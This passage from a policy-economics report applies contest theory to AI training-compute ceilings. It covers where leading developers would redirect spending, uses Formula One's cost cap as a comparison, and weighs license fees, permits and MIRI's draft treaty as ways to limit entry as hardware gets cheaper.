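The possibility of a release also reduces the number of developers who enter. Suppose a lead lasts 12 months and is worth $6 billion if nobody publishes a model trained at the ceiling, but lasts four months and is worth $2 billion if somebody does. Each developer publishes with a probability of 5 percent. When a run costs $160 million, eight developers enter, because a ninth would expect a loss. Without the risk of a release, ten would enter. When the cost of a run falls to $22 million, the number of entrants rises to ten, compared with 14 without the risk, and the chance of a release rises from 34 to 40 percent. Total spending falls from $4.5 billion to $4.2 billion, whereas without the risk it would have risen from $5.6 billion to $5.9 billion.

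## Where the leader competes instead

Under a ceiling, a leader cannot answer a new rival or a good free model with a larger training run. It can still spend more on research, data, staff, customers and chips, and the largest developers have plenty of money left for this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its stock market listing. That would pay for about 800 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at March's rental price. How much a leader would spend in these other areas depends on how close the contest is, which depends in turn on how many rivals cheaper hardware brings in.

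### Contests with several inputs

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, analyze two contestants who can each improve their chances in several ways. With compute and research as the inputs, each contestant gets a score:

score = computeᶜ × researchᵇ

The exponents c and b are weights. If b is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in research raises the score by about 0.5 percent. A contestant's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores. Because the inputs are multiplied, a contestant that lacks either input scores zero. This suits model training, where research is useless without compute.

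Let w be a contestant's chance of winning. If it spends 1 percent more on research, its chance rises by b × w × (1 − w) percentage points, which is worth 1 percent of bVw(1 − w). The extra research costs 1 percent of what it already spends. It stops adding research when the two are equal, so

spending on research = bVw(1 − w).

With two contestants, w(1 − w) is the same for both, so they spend the same amount, but the stronger one gets more out of it.

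Arbatskaya and Mialon then restrict one of the inputs and prove that spending on the others rises if and only if the restriction makes the contest more even. A training-compute ceiling makes the contest more even if compute was the leader's advantage, because neither contestant has more compute than the other once both train at K.

The next table applies their model to a $10 billion prize, with both weights at 0.5. In the top row, the leader's advantage in each input doubles its odds of winning, so its odds are 4 to 1 without a ceiling and 2 to 1 with one. A run at the ceiling costs $160 million.

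| Leader's odds from compute alone | Leader's odds from research alone | Leader's chance: no ceiling → ceiling | Research spending per contestant | Total spending, both contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 80% → 67% | $0.8 billion → $1.1 billion | $3.2 billion → $2.5 billion |
| 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 67% → 80% | $1.1 billion → $0.8 billion | $4.4 billion → $1.9 billion |
| 8 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 89% → 50% | $0.5 billion → $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion → $2.8 billion |

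In the middle row, compute was the follower's strength, so the ceiling makes the contest less even and research spending falls. Total spending usually falls too, because contestants no longer compete over compute. Total spending rises in the bottom row because the leader's compute advantage was so large that the follower had hardly competed before. If both are equally good at research and the runs cost little, total spending rises only if the leader's chance of winning without a ceiling was above about 85 percent.

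Once both contestants train at K, the cost of a run no longer affects research spending. In the top row, each still spends $1.1 billion on research when the run costs $22 million instead of $160 million. But much research is experiments run on the same kinds of chips, so the same money would pay for about seven times as many operations. Cheaper hardware therefore lets the leader do more research on the same budget, even though the ceiling rules out a larger training run.

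As hardware gets cheaper each year, contestants also have more incentive to break the ceiling by hiding part of a run. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that a contestant wants to exceed an agreed cap if the input at the cap costs less than the input's weight times Vw(1 − w). In the top row, when a run costs $160 million, one more dollar of training compute would bring a contestant about $7. At $22 million, it would bring about $50.

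Two developers with similar access to compute could both gain from a ceiling, since each saves money and neither gives up an advantage, but a leader with better access might not gain. In the top row, the leader's expected profit falls from $6.4 billion to $5.4 billion, while the follower's rises from $0.4 billion to $2.1 billion. Even developers that would gain have reason to insist that the ceiling bind everyone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

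### How entry changes the leader's other spending

Arbatskaya and Mialon consider only two contestants, but the formula bVw(1 − w) also applies to a larger field because the reasoning behind it does not depend on the number of rivals. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning spends 0.16bV on an uncapped input with weight b. It spends 0.25bV at 50 percent and 0.16bV again at 20 percent. Extra research does little for a contestant far ahead, because it will probably win anyway, or for one with a small chance, because it is likely to lose even after a large improvement.

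Entry therefore first raises the leader's spending on uncapped inputs and later lowers it. Suppose everyone trains at the ceiling, the prize is $10 billion, research has a weight of 0.5, and the leader is good enough at research to beat a single follower 80 percent of the time:

| Followers | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's research spending | Research spending per follower | Total research spending |
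|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $0.80 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2 | 72% | $1.00 billion | $0.60 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 5 | 59% | $1.21 billion | $0.38 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 9 | 49% | $1.25 billion | $0.27 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 21 | 34% | $1.12 billion | $0.15 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 213 | 7% | $0.31 billion | $0.02 billion | $5.0 billion |

If research and the training run were a follower's only costs, 21 followers could enter without losing money when a run costs $160 million, and 213 could when it costs $22 million. Real followers have other fixed costs, such as a minimum staff, which would keep the field much smaller. The leader's research spending rises until there are about nine followers, then falls. Total research spending keeps rising towards bV, or $5 billion, because the new followers add more than the leader cuts.

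Today's leaders could be on either side of the peak, depending on their chances of winning, which nobody can observe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the top, so probably none of them has more than an even chance of winning a race for a single prize. If so, each would spend slightly less on uncapped inputs if another serious rival entered. A leader that had pulled far ahead would spend more.

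Leaks reduce the leader's incentive further. Suppose that whatever the leader's research does for its own score, it also does a share λ of that for every follower's score, because followers copy it. The leader's spending then falls to

b(1 − λ)Vw(1 − w).

If followers get half the benefit of an input, the leader spends half as much on it. A leader under a training-compute ceiling would therefore prefer inputs that are hard to copy, even if they improve the model less.

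### When one input can replace another

In the multiplicative model, every input is essential. That is less true of selling AI products, since a developer with a mediocre AI model and millions of existing users may still sell a lot. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, adds the effects of the inputs together, so a contestant can win with only one of them.

In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, total spending (rent dissipation) always rises when equal contestants get another input. Hausken finds that it can fall. In his main case, one input has constant returns and the others have diminishing returns. Contestants replace some of the constant-returns input with the most productive units of the others, so they get the same score for less money.

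In the additive model, whether a ceiling saves money depends on which input it restricts. Suppose two equal developers compete for $10 billion, and each spends $1.5 billion on an input with constant returns and $0.5 billion on one with diminishing returns, for a total of $4 billion. If a law banned the input with diminishing returns, each would spend $2.5 billion on the other, and the total would rise to $5 billion. If the law banned the constant-returns input instead, the total would fall to $2.5 billion, assuming the total return on the remaining input is proportional to the square root of spending.

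Scaling laws show diminishing returns to training compute. If research had constant returns, a ceiling on compute would push developers towards the more expensive outcome. But new ideas may also get harder to find, and the additive model does not describe training very well, though it is more useful for thinking about customers and distribution.

Contestants can also shift towards costs that they pay only if they win. A city bidding for the Olympics, for instance, pays for its campaign whether or not it wins, but builds the promised stadiums only if it gets the Games. *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests* (Lagerlöf, 2017) studies contests with both kinds of cost. A contestant with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects to pay ten cents for each dollar it promises. More rivals lower each contestant's chance of winning, which makes promises cheaper relative to spending up front.

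When the two kinds of spending matter equally and the scores work as in a simple lottery contest, his formulas give these amounts for a $10 billion prize:

| Contestants | Up-front spending, each | Paid only by the winner | Expected total | Total if all spending were up front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 10 | $0.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion | $9.0 billion |

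Total spending is always lower than in the same contest with only up-front spending, because the winner's promises make the prize worth less to it. If one kind of spending can't easily replace the other, both kinds may rise or fall together as more competitors enter.

AI developers have several costs of this kind. They pay resellers a share of each sale, and they need more chips to serve customers only once those customers arrive. As more entrants make winning less likely, a leader would probably offer partners and customers better terms rather than commit more money in advance.

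### Research and experiments

Research is the largest uncapped input for which figures exist. Final runs accounted for between 10 and 23 percent of research compute spending at the three developers that Denain and Wu examined. Applying their percentages to the companies' budgets shows how little a ceiling on final runs would do to equalize them:

| Developer | Research compute | Final runs | Everything else |
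|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million |

If all three companies had spent the same on final runs, OpenAI would still have spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai on experiments and other research compute. Denain and Wu caution that these ratios compare dollars, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while researchers wait between runs or look for errors, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

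OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even as it spent more on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was not under a compute ceiling. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run partly to market pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, and expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Still, the spending shows that a leading developer can find productive uses for billions of dollars of compute outside the final run.

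AI agents are adding to this demand. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. A developer's own costs are lower, and no spending can double monthly for long. But if agents do more of the research, a leader could expand its research by using more chips, without hiring more people. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to rivals. A ceiling on training runs would still allow this, and falling hardware prices would make it cheaper.

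Followers can quickly copy some of the leader's results. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek trained R1, its answer to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of what o1 took by one speculative estimate.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, because followers need time to work out the details. Some innovations also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, which favors whoever can afford the largest runs. A ceiling would remove this second advantage, because nobody could use an innovation in a run above K.

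A ceiling might also make leaders more willing to experiment. Epoch AI suggests they may prefer proven methods now because a failed experiment on a very large run is expensive. When a full-size run costs $160 million, and later $22 million, a leader could try an unusual design and train again if it failed. A newcomer that can afford only one run could not take the same risk.

### Data

Spending on data is hard to measure, and some data is much easier to copy than other data. Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, so a leader that sells access to its model also lets competitors copy some of its advantage. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens of training text this way. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer many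 of DeepSeek-R1's abilities to another model.

Epoch AI thinks that training on such text can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though the evidence is weak and the savings were much larger on mathematics problems than on difficult science questions. Smaller models also lose more of the original's abilities. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored about 80 percent, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

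A leader could respond by reserving its strongest models for internal use or selected customers. Followers would then have less to copy, but the leader would give up some sales. This protection might be worth more under the ceiling, because followers could match the leader's compute and would mainly lack its know-how.

Practice environments for reinforcement learning are harder to copy from outside. A model in one of these environments tries tasks, such as fixing a program, and learns from the results. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own environments, since copying only a model's answers does not reproduce everything the model learned by trial and error.

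### Running models and reaching customers

A ceiling on training does not limit how long a finished model can work on a problem. Reasoning models often give better answers when they process more text before responding, and agents can work on one task for hours. A leader could sell a better service from a model trained at K by using more compute for each request. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so developers and chip makers are also getting more of this work from the same chips.

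Anthropic's accounts, as Tom's Hardware breaks them down, allow a rough comparison of what one leader spends on training and research, on running models and on selling them:

| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Compute for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
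| Compute for free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Partner fees and marketing, calculated from margins | about $0.1 billion | about $3.1 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more on partner fees and marketing than on the compute that served its paying customers. Its total sales and marketing costs grew sixteenfold in a year, while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Partner fees go to the cloud platforms and other companies that resell Claude, so they rise and fall with sales. These fees resemble the winner-pay spending in Lagerlöf's model, although Anthropic's rapid growth would have raised them without any change in strategy.

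A newcomer can copy the technique of longer reasoning by renting chips, but it may not find enough of them. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, and that short-term compute usually costs more per unit. A developer that signed compute contracts a year or more ago has an advantage while the shortage lasts. Once the shortage ends, a newcomer can buy capacity as its sales grow.

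Customers are harder to win over quickly. Almost 12,000 organizations now pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from under 1,000 the year before, and about 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Many of these customers pay by usage rather than for a fixed period, which should make it easier to try a rival. But a company that has built its software and internal procedures around one model has to test and adapt them before switching. A newcomer can offer its model through the same cloud platforms as the leader if it gives them a share of the revenue, but building software that customers like as much takes longer.

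### Staff and chips

Researchers are scarcer than money at the leading companies, so a leader with spare funds could try to hire more of them. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even when adjusted for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, which Epoch AI attributes partly to pay.

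A newcomer can hire experienced people away from a leader if it offers enough. But the number of such people hardly changes in the short run, so when developers all try to hire more of them, they mostly raise salaries. The higher salaries transfer money from developers to researchers, so they are not wasted in the way a duplicated experiment is. They do increase F for every developer, which is hardest on followers with small budgets.

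Chips are the largest commitment by far. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centers. Tom's Hardware added up all the deals named in the filing and got a higher total, about $782 billion to $807 billion through 2036, but that sum mixes guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

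A tiny fraction of this capacity could complete a training run at a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under such a ceiling, the rest would be useful for experiments, agents and customers. Anthropic has to pay for most of the chips whether or not it wins. It can leave its contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon, worth at least $385 billion together, only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after the initial periods expire in early 2027.

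Some developers have contracts that oblige them to pay for chips whether or not they use them. If lawmakers imposed a low ceiling tomorrow, these developers would have far more chips than their final training runs needed. They could rent some to others, which would lower prices and help newcomers reach the ceiling, or they could use them to outspend newcomers on compute for everything except final runs. Additional experiments would cost them little, at least until customers needed the same capacity.

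### Raising rivals' costs

A leader could make competing more expensive for others instead of improving its own model. Economists usually credit this idea to a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Hausken includes it among the many kinds of effort contestants use.

In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, a developer can gain by raising the price its rival pays for research. Suppose two equal developers both train at the ceiling and compete for $10 billion, with research at a weight of 0.5. Each expects a profit of $3.75 billion before paying for its training run. If one could double its rival's research price, its own chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59 percent and its expected profit to about $4.6 billion. It would therefore pay up to roughly $0.9 billion for something that had this effect, as an exclusive contract with a chip supplier might.

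The deals reported so far have been large purchases rather than attempts to exclude rivals. Tom's Hardware's detailed account of Anthropic's chip contracts mentions long terms and minimum payments but no promise by a supplier to refuse other developers. Some suppliers sell to their own rivals. The Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its models while competing with it. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These companies apparently expect to gain more from renting out chips than from withholding them. That could change if a compute ceiling made the competition closer, because a small disadvantage for a rival would then matter more.

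Large orders can still raise rivals' costs without an exclusive clause. When supply is short, rivals have to bid against the leader for chips. But a developer that expects to need the chips would place the same order, so an observer can't tell the purpose of a contract from its size.

Leaders can gain a similar advantage by lobbying for licensing requirements. A fixed licensing cost is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but a serious one for a newcomer. This gives leaders a commercial reason to support licensing, which grows stronger as cheaper hardware allows more newcomers to compete. Having this incentive doesn't prove that it is why a particular developer supports regulation. Anthropic's draft bill on testing and independent evaluation, for example, would probably burden small developers more than large ones, but it would also address risks that the company has discussed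 for years.

### Formula One

Formula One, the motor racing championship, restricts several of the inputs its teams compete with. The teams design their own cars, and before 2021 the richest could outspend the rest. Since then, a cost cap has limited each team's annual spending. Barretto explains in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* that the cap was meant to make the championship more competitive and the teams financially stable. The sport also limits aerodynamic testing in wind tunnels and computer simulations, and gives the most successful teams the smallest allowances.

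Under the sliding scale, the previous season's champion has been allowed 70 percent of the standard amount since 2022, or 28 wind-tunnel runs a week, according to Formula 1. New teams get as much as the team that finished last. The allowances change twice a year to reflect the current standings. GPblog's *2026 wind tunnel allocation time* gives these figures for the start of the 2026 season:

| Team | Position in 2025 | Wind-tunnel allowance |
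|---|---|---|
| McLaren | 1st | 70% |
| Mercedes | 2nd | 75% |
| Red Bull | 3rd | 80% |
| Ferrari | 4th | 85% |
| Alpine | 10th | 115% |
| Audi and Cadillac | New | 115% |

The cost cap has large exceptions, including drivers' salaries, the three highest-paid staff members, marketing, travel and staff bonuses, according to Autosport. Contest theory would predict that a rich team spends the money it can no longer put into its car on these inputs, above all on drivers and star engineers, who resemble the few researchers AI developers compete for. Teams plausibly did this, but only a comparison of salaries before and after 2021 could confirm it. Autosport describes teams under the cap weighing which parts to develop and how many of each to make, whereas the richest could once have done everything.

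The growth of Formula One's rules is better evidence that teams shift spending to uncapped areas. According to F1Technical's *The evolution of Formula One's Cost Cap*, the sport has set separate limits on investment in facilities such as wind tunnels and simulators and, since 2023, on engine makers' development budgets. In 2026 the cap rose from $135 million to $215 million, partly because it now covers items that used to be exempt. *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the operational rules of the FIA, the sport's governing body, also restricts engine test benches and requires factories to shut down for set periods. Rule-makers would have had little reason to restrict so many inputs if teams had saved the money.

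The FIA also tried to stop Formula 1 teams from shifting effort between years. A team with a comfortable lead could have used its testing allowance to prepare early for the 2026 car designs. The FIA banned wind-tunnel work on those designs from December 2023 until the start of 2025 to limit the advantage any team could build (RaceFans, *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs*, 2023). An AI leader under a ceiling could similarly use its spare chips for research that pays off only in the next generation of models.

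It is hard to tell whether the limits have made the racing more even. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, with both limits in force, and McLaren secured the 2025 teams' title with several races to spare. But different teams have dominated in different years. New car designs in 2022 also changed the order of the teams, so comparing results before and after the cap doesn't isolate the cap's effect.

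Arbatskaya and Mialon's model suggests that a handicap of this size would have only a modest effect. Suppose aerodynamic testing has a weight of 0.5 and a leader would beat a rival 80 percent of the time with equal testing. If the leader gets 70 percent of the standard allowance and the rival gets 115 percent, the leader's chance falls only to about 76 percent, because its other advantages outweigh the testing handicap. Each team spends about 15 percent more on an unrestricted input because the contest is closer.

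The evidence on entry is limited too. Ten Formula 1 teams competed in 2022 and 2023, and eleven do in 2026. Audi took over an existing team, so Cadillac is the only addition. Lower spending by the leaders and a generous testing allowance may have made entry more attractive, but a new team also needs approval and pays fees to join. One new team in five years is too little to estimate how many AI developers would enter when a training run gets cheaper.

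Enforcement seems to have worked reasonably well. Red Bull exceeded the cap in 2021, but the governing body found all ten teams compliant in 2022 and 2023, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* The governing body knows who the teams are and can audit their accounts. A regulator of AI training would first have to find out who is training a model, possibly in a country that does not cooperate.

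Unlike a limit in dollars, a compute ceiling also needs no adjustment for local salaries, because a FLOP is the same everywhere. RacingNews365 reports that Audi is to receive a higher cap because salaries in Switzerland, where it has its team, are about 35 to 45 percent higher than in Britain and Italy.

But Formula One limits each team's total simulation in each period, while the ceiling K would limit only the size of each training run. A racing team can't get around its limit by running many small simulations, but an AI leader could lawfully run as many experiments below K as its chips allow, and cheaper hardware would increase that number every year. Formula One also sets each team's allowance by a public ranking. AI has many competing benchmarks instead of a single ranking, and a developer threatened with a smaller allowance could hold back its best model to appear further behind.

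## Holding down entry as hardware gets cheaper

A regulator might want few developers at the ceiling, because a larger field duplicates more research, makes an open-weight release more likely and gives inspectors more sites to watch. Chips get cheaper every year and more developers can afford to reach the ceiling, so a rule that holds the field at ten developers today may not do so in five years. No regulator has tried to limit entry in this way, and the figures for fees and permits below are derived from the contest model.

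### A license fee

Under free entry, a license fee works like a higher entry cost. The highest fee that N equal developers can pay without expecting a loss is

fee = V/N − F − pK.

The table applies this to the usual $10 billion prize and $400 million of other entry costs, with a target of ten developers.

| | Run costs $160 million | Run costs $22 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developers without a fee | 17 | 23 |
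| Fee that holds the field at ten | $440 million | $578 million |
| Revenue from the fee | $4.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Spending on runs and other entry costs, with the fee | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| The same spending without a fee | $9.5 billion | $9.7 billion |

The ten developers still spend as much as the prize is worth, but almost half of that money now goes to the treasury, and the share later rises above half. Without the fee, additional developers would have spent most of that money on research programs much like the existing ones.

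The fee doesn't have to be exact. When a run costs $160 million, any fee above $349 million keeps an eleventh developer out. When the cost of a run falls to $22 million, the minimum fee rises to about $487 million, so the regulator has to raise the fee during the five years. If the regulator left it at $440 million, only one more developer would enter.

Misjudging the prize, V, would matter far more. If V were really $100 billion, a $440 million fee would leave room for 100 developers, and limiting entry to ten would take a fee of $9.4 billion.

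When the prize shrinks as rivals enter, the fee also raises prices for customers. In the earlier example, seven developers enter, although three would give the largest combined gain. A fee of $1.94 billion per developer limits entry to three. Buyers lose about $4 billion compared with having seven developers, but the fee brings in $5.8 billion, enough for the government to compensate them if it chose to.

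A fee would favor rich developers. With a $440 million fee, a start-up would need $1 billion before earning anything, instead of $560 million. If the number of developers with a given budget follows the power law used earlier, 25 to 44 percent fewer could raise that much. The fee would be about a third of 1 percent of Anthropic's cash. A fee that rose with revenue would burden start-ups less but would no longer keep them out.

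States are harder to deter. A government that trains its own model pays the fee to itself, and a foreign government doesn't have to pay it. A state that did pay might still enter. If it valued independence from foreign suppliers at $500 million, it would accept the $440 million fee in a field of up to 20 entrants.

### Lowering the ceiling

The regulator could also change K. A ceiling meant to limit capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, K must fall by two thirds a year to keep the capability of the best permitted model constant. But a lower K also makes a run cheaper. To keep the cost of a run constant while price-performance grows by 49 percent a year, K would have to rise by 49 percent a year.

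The next table starts from a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and compares three rules after five years.

| Rule for K | K after five years (FLOP) | Cost of a run | Effective compute, today = 1 | Developers, F = $400 million | Developers, F = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as algorithms improve | 4 × 10²³ | $90,000 | 1 | 24 | 497 |
| Stays fixed | 10²⁶ | $22 million | 243 | 23 | 238 |
| Rises as chips get cheaper | 7 × 10²⁶ | $160 million | about 1,800 | 17 | 55 |

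With F at $400 million, lowering K adds hardly any more entrants, because the training run is already a small part of the total cost. If a small team can manage with an F of $20 million, lowering K roughly doubles the number of entrants.

Lowering K from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP immediately reduces the cost of a run to $16 million, which would otherwise take six or seven years of hardware progress. With F at $400 million, the field grows from 17 to 24 developers. But a less capable model may also be worth less. If the cut reduced the prize by a quarter, to $7.5 billion, the field would grow to only 18, and a slightly smaller prize would leave it at 17.

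A regulator therefore can't hold down both capability and entry with K alone. It could use K to limit capability, but would need another tool, such as a fee or a permit, to limit the number of developers.

### Permits and limits on the number of runs

A regulator could set the number of runs instead of setting a price and waiting to see who enters. Suppose it auctions ten permits a round, each allowing one run at the ceiling, and lets no developer hold more than one. Equal developers would bid up to $440 million each when a run costs $160 million, and up to $578 million when it costs $22 million. The auction price rises as chips get cheaper, and the regulator doesn't have to know V or p.

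If the regulator gave the permits away, the companies that received them would keep their value as profit. Ten permits worth $440 million each would give companies $4.4 billion to lobby for.

The limit of one permit per developer matters most when there are few permits. If there are only two, the second is worth $4.44 billion to a newcomer but $5 billion to the holder of the first, which would then have no rival. Without the limit, the holder would buy the second permit and leave it unused. With ten permits, removing one rival raises a developer's expected winnings by only $111 million, so hoarding isn't profitable.

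Christoph (2026) makes the closest published proposal in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article. A regulator would cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in each period and require tradable permits for it. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of compute. Auction revenue could pay for audits and testing in countries that lack them.

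A cap on total compute limits the number of developers only indirectly. A yearly total of 10²⁷ FLOP allows ten runs of 10²⁶ or a hundred of 10²⁵. If every developer earned a safety weight of one half, the same permits would cover twenty runs of 10²⁶. Christoph also warns that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research.

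He would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Falling hardware prices make that harder, because a developer that trains without a permit saves $440 million now but would save $578 million five years from now. If audits catch one such run in four, the penalty has to exceed $1.8 billion now and $2.3 billion then, and a start-up could go bankrupt instead of paying.

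Cap-and-trade can also be used to encourage entry. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to help academics and small companies that can't afford large amounts of compute. According to the conference abstract, *Position*, their system would reduce the compute used to run finished models and let efficient developers profit from what they save.

### How the remaining developers respond

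Restricting entry changes how hard the admitted contestants try. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an organizer who knows every applicant's ability, admits only the best, and has a fixed prize budget. To get the highest individual effort, the organizer should admit two contestants and give the winner the whole budget. To get the highest total effort, the organizer should admit more, but never more than about 32 percent of a large field, and give equal prizes to all but one of those admitted.

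*Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concluded that everyone tries hardest when the organizer admits all applicants. The two papers differ on what a contestant should infer from being admitted. With three applicants and two places, a contestant gets in only if at least one rival is weaker, so being admitted is some evidence that its rivals are not strong. Sun and colleagues' formula appears to leave this out.

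A direct calculation for that small case supports Liu and colleagues. With abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a single prize of 1, a contestant of ability 0.5 makes an effort of about 0.15 if only the best two compete and 0.08 if all three do. For a contestant of ability 1, the figures are 0.77 and 0.67.

The earlier formula for research spending gives a similar result for equal developers at a training-compute ceiling. With a $10 billion prize and a weight of 0.5 on research, each developer spends about $210 million on research in a field of 23, $450 million in a field of ten, and $1.25 billion in a field of two. Total research spending falls only from $4.8 billion to $4.5 billion when the field shrinks from 23 to ten. A regulator that wanted to slow research would therefore gain little from limiting the field to ten.

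### Joint projects

Developers or states could also share one project. If ten members split the $560 million cost, each would pay $56 million, and together they would save about $5 billion compared with running ten separate projects. They would lose the variety of ten separate attempts, but could recover some of that variety by doing ten runs at the ceiling under one research program, for a total of $2 billion.

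Keeping the members of a joint project together is harder. If the prize is fixed at $10 billion, each member can expect a tenth of it, or $944 million after its share of the costs. A member that left and competed on equal terms with the project would have an even chance of winning the whole prize, and that chance would be worth $4.4 billion after costs. Cheaper runs barely change the incentive to leave, but they mean more members can afford to do so. A joint project therefore needs a ban on rival runs or control over the chips. If the prize is a market, the project would also be a monopoly.

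### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prevent the creation of superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Limiting the number of developers is not itself a goal of the treaty, but the treaty would need most of the tools that could do it.

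| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Later training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

One note in the draft describes the middle band as requiring reports but not approval, though the draft's Article IV and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) both require approval.

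The separate limit on later training covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Nobody can withdraw published weights, but a treaty can forbid large improvements to those models. The draft applies the limit to each training run separately, so inspectors would have to detect a developer that stayed under it by training the same model in several smaller runs.

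A training run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. At that price, hardware costs exclude almost nobody with a serious research team. The draft agreement relies on inspectors and chip controls rather than price. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. Controlling access to chips thus works partly like a license, and it can constrain states that would ignore a fee.

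The treaty's technical body could propose new thresholds as algorithms improve. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block a lower ceiling, even if its own researchers had made the old one unsafe.

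The draft also restricts research on methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for powerful models, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The council could limit chip production too. If these controls worked, they would slow the fall in p, unlike the fees and permits above, but computing would also stay more expensive for permitted uses.

### Sixteen chips after five years

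Under the draft, any cluster faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Members would have 120 days to find and register such clusters, and would update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed with 8-bit numbers would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

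If price-performance grew by 49 percent a year, the same $500,000 would buy 7.3 times as much speed after five years. The 730 days would shrink to about 100. At 37 percent a year, they would shrink to about 150.

A cluster that fast would no longer be exempt, because the draft defines the limit by speed, not price. A legal unregistered cluster would still need 730 days, but it would cost only $68,000, so someone with $500,000 could buy seven. The draft forbids linking such clusters or moving chips between them to avoid monitoring, and inspectors would have to detect violations.

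Better algorithms would weaken the limit faster than cheaper chips would. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is below the draft's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could finish the training in three days. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

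### The burden of verification

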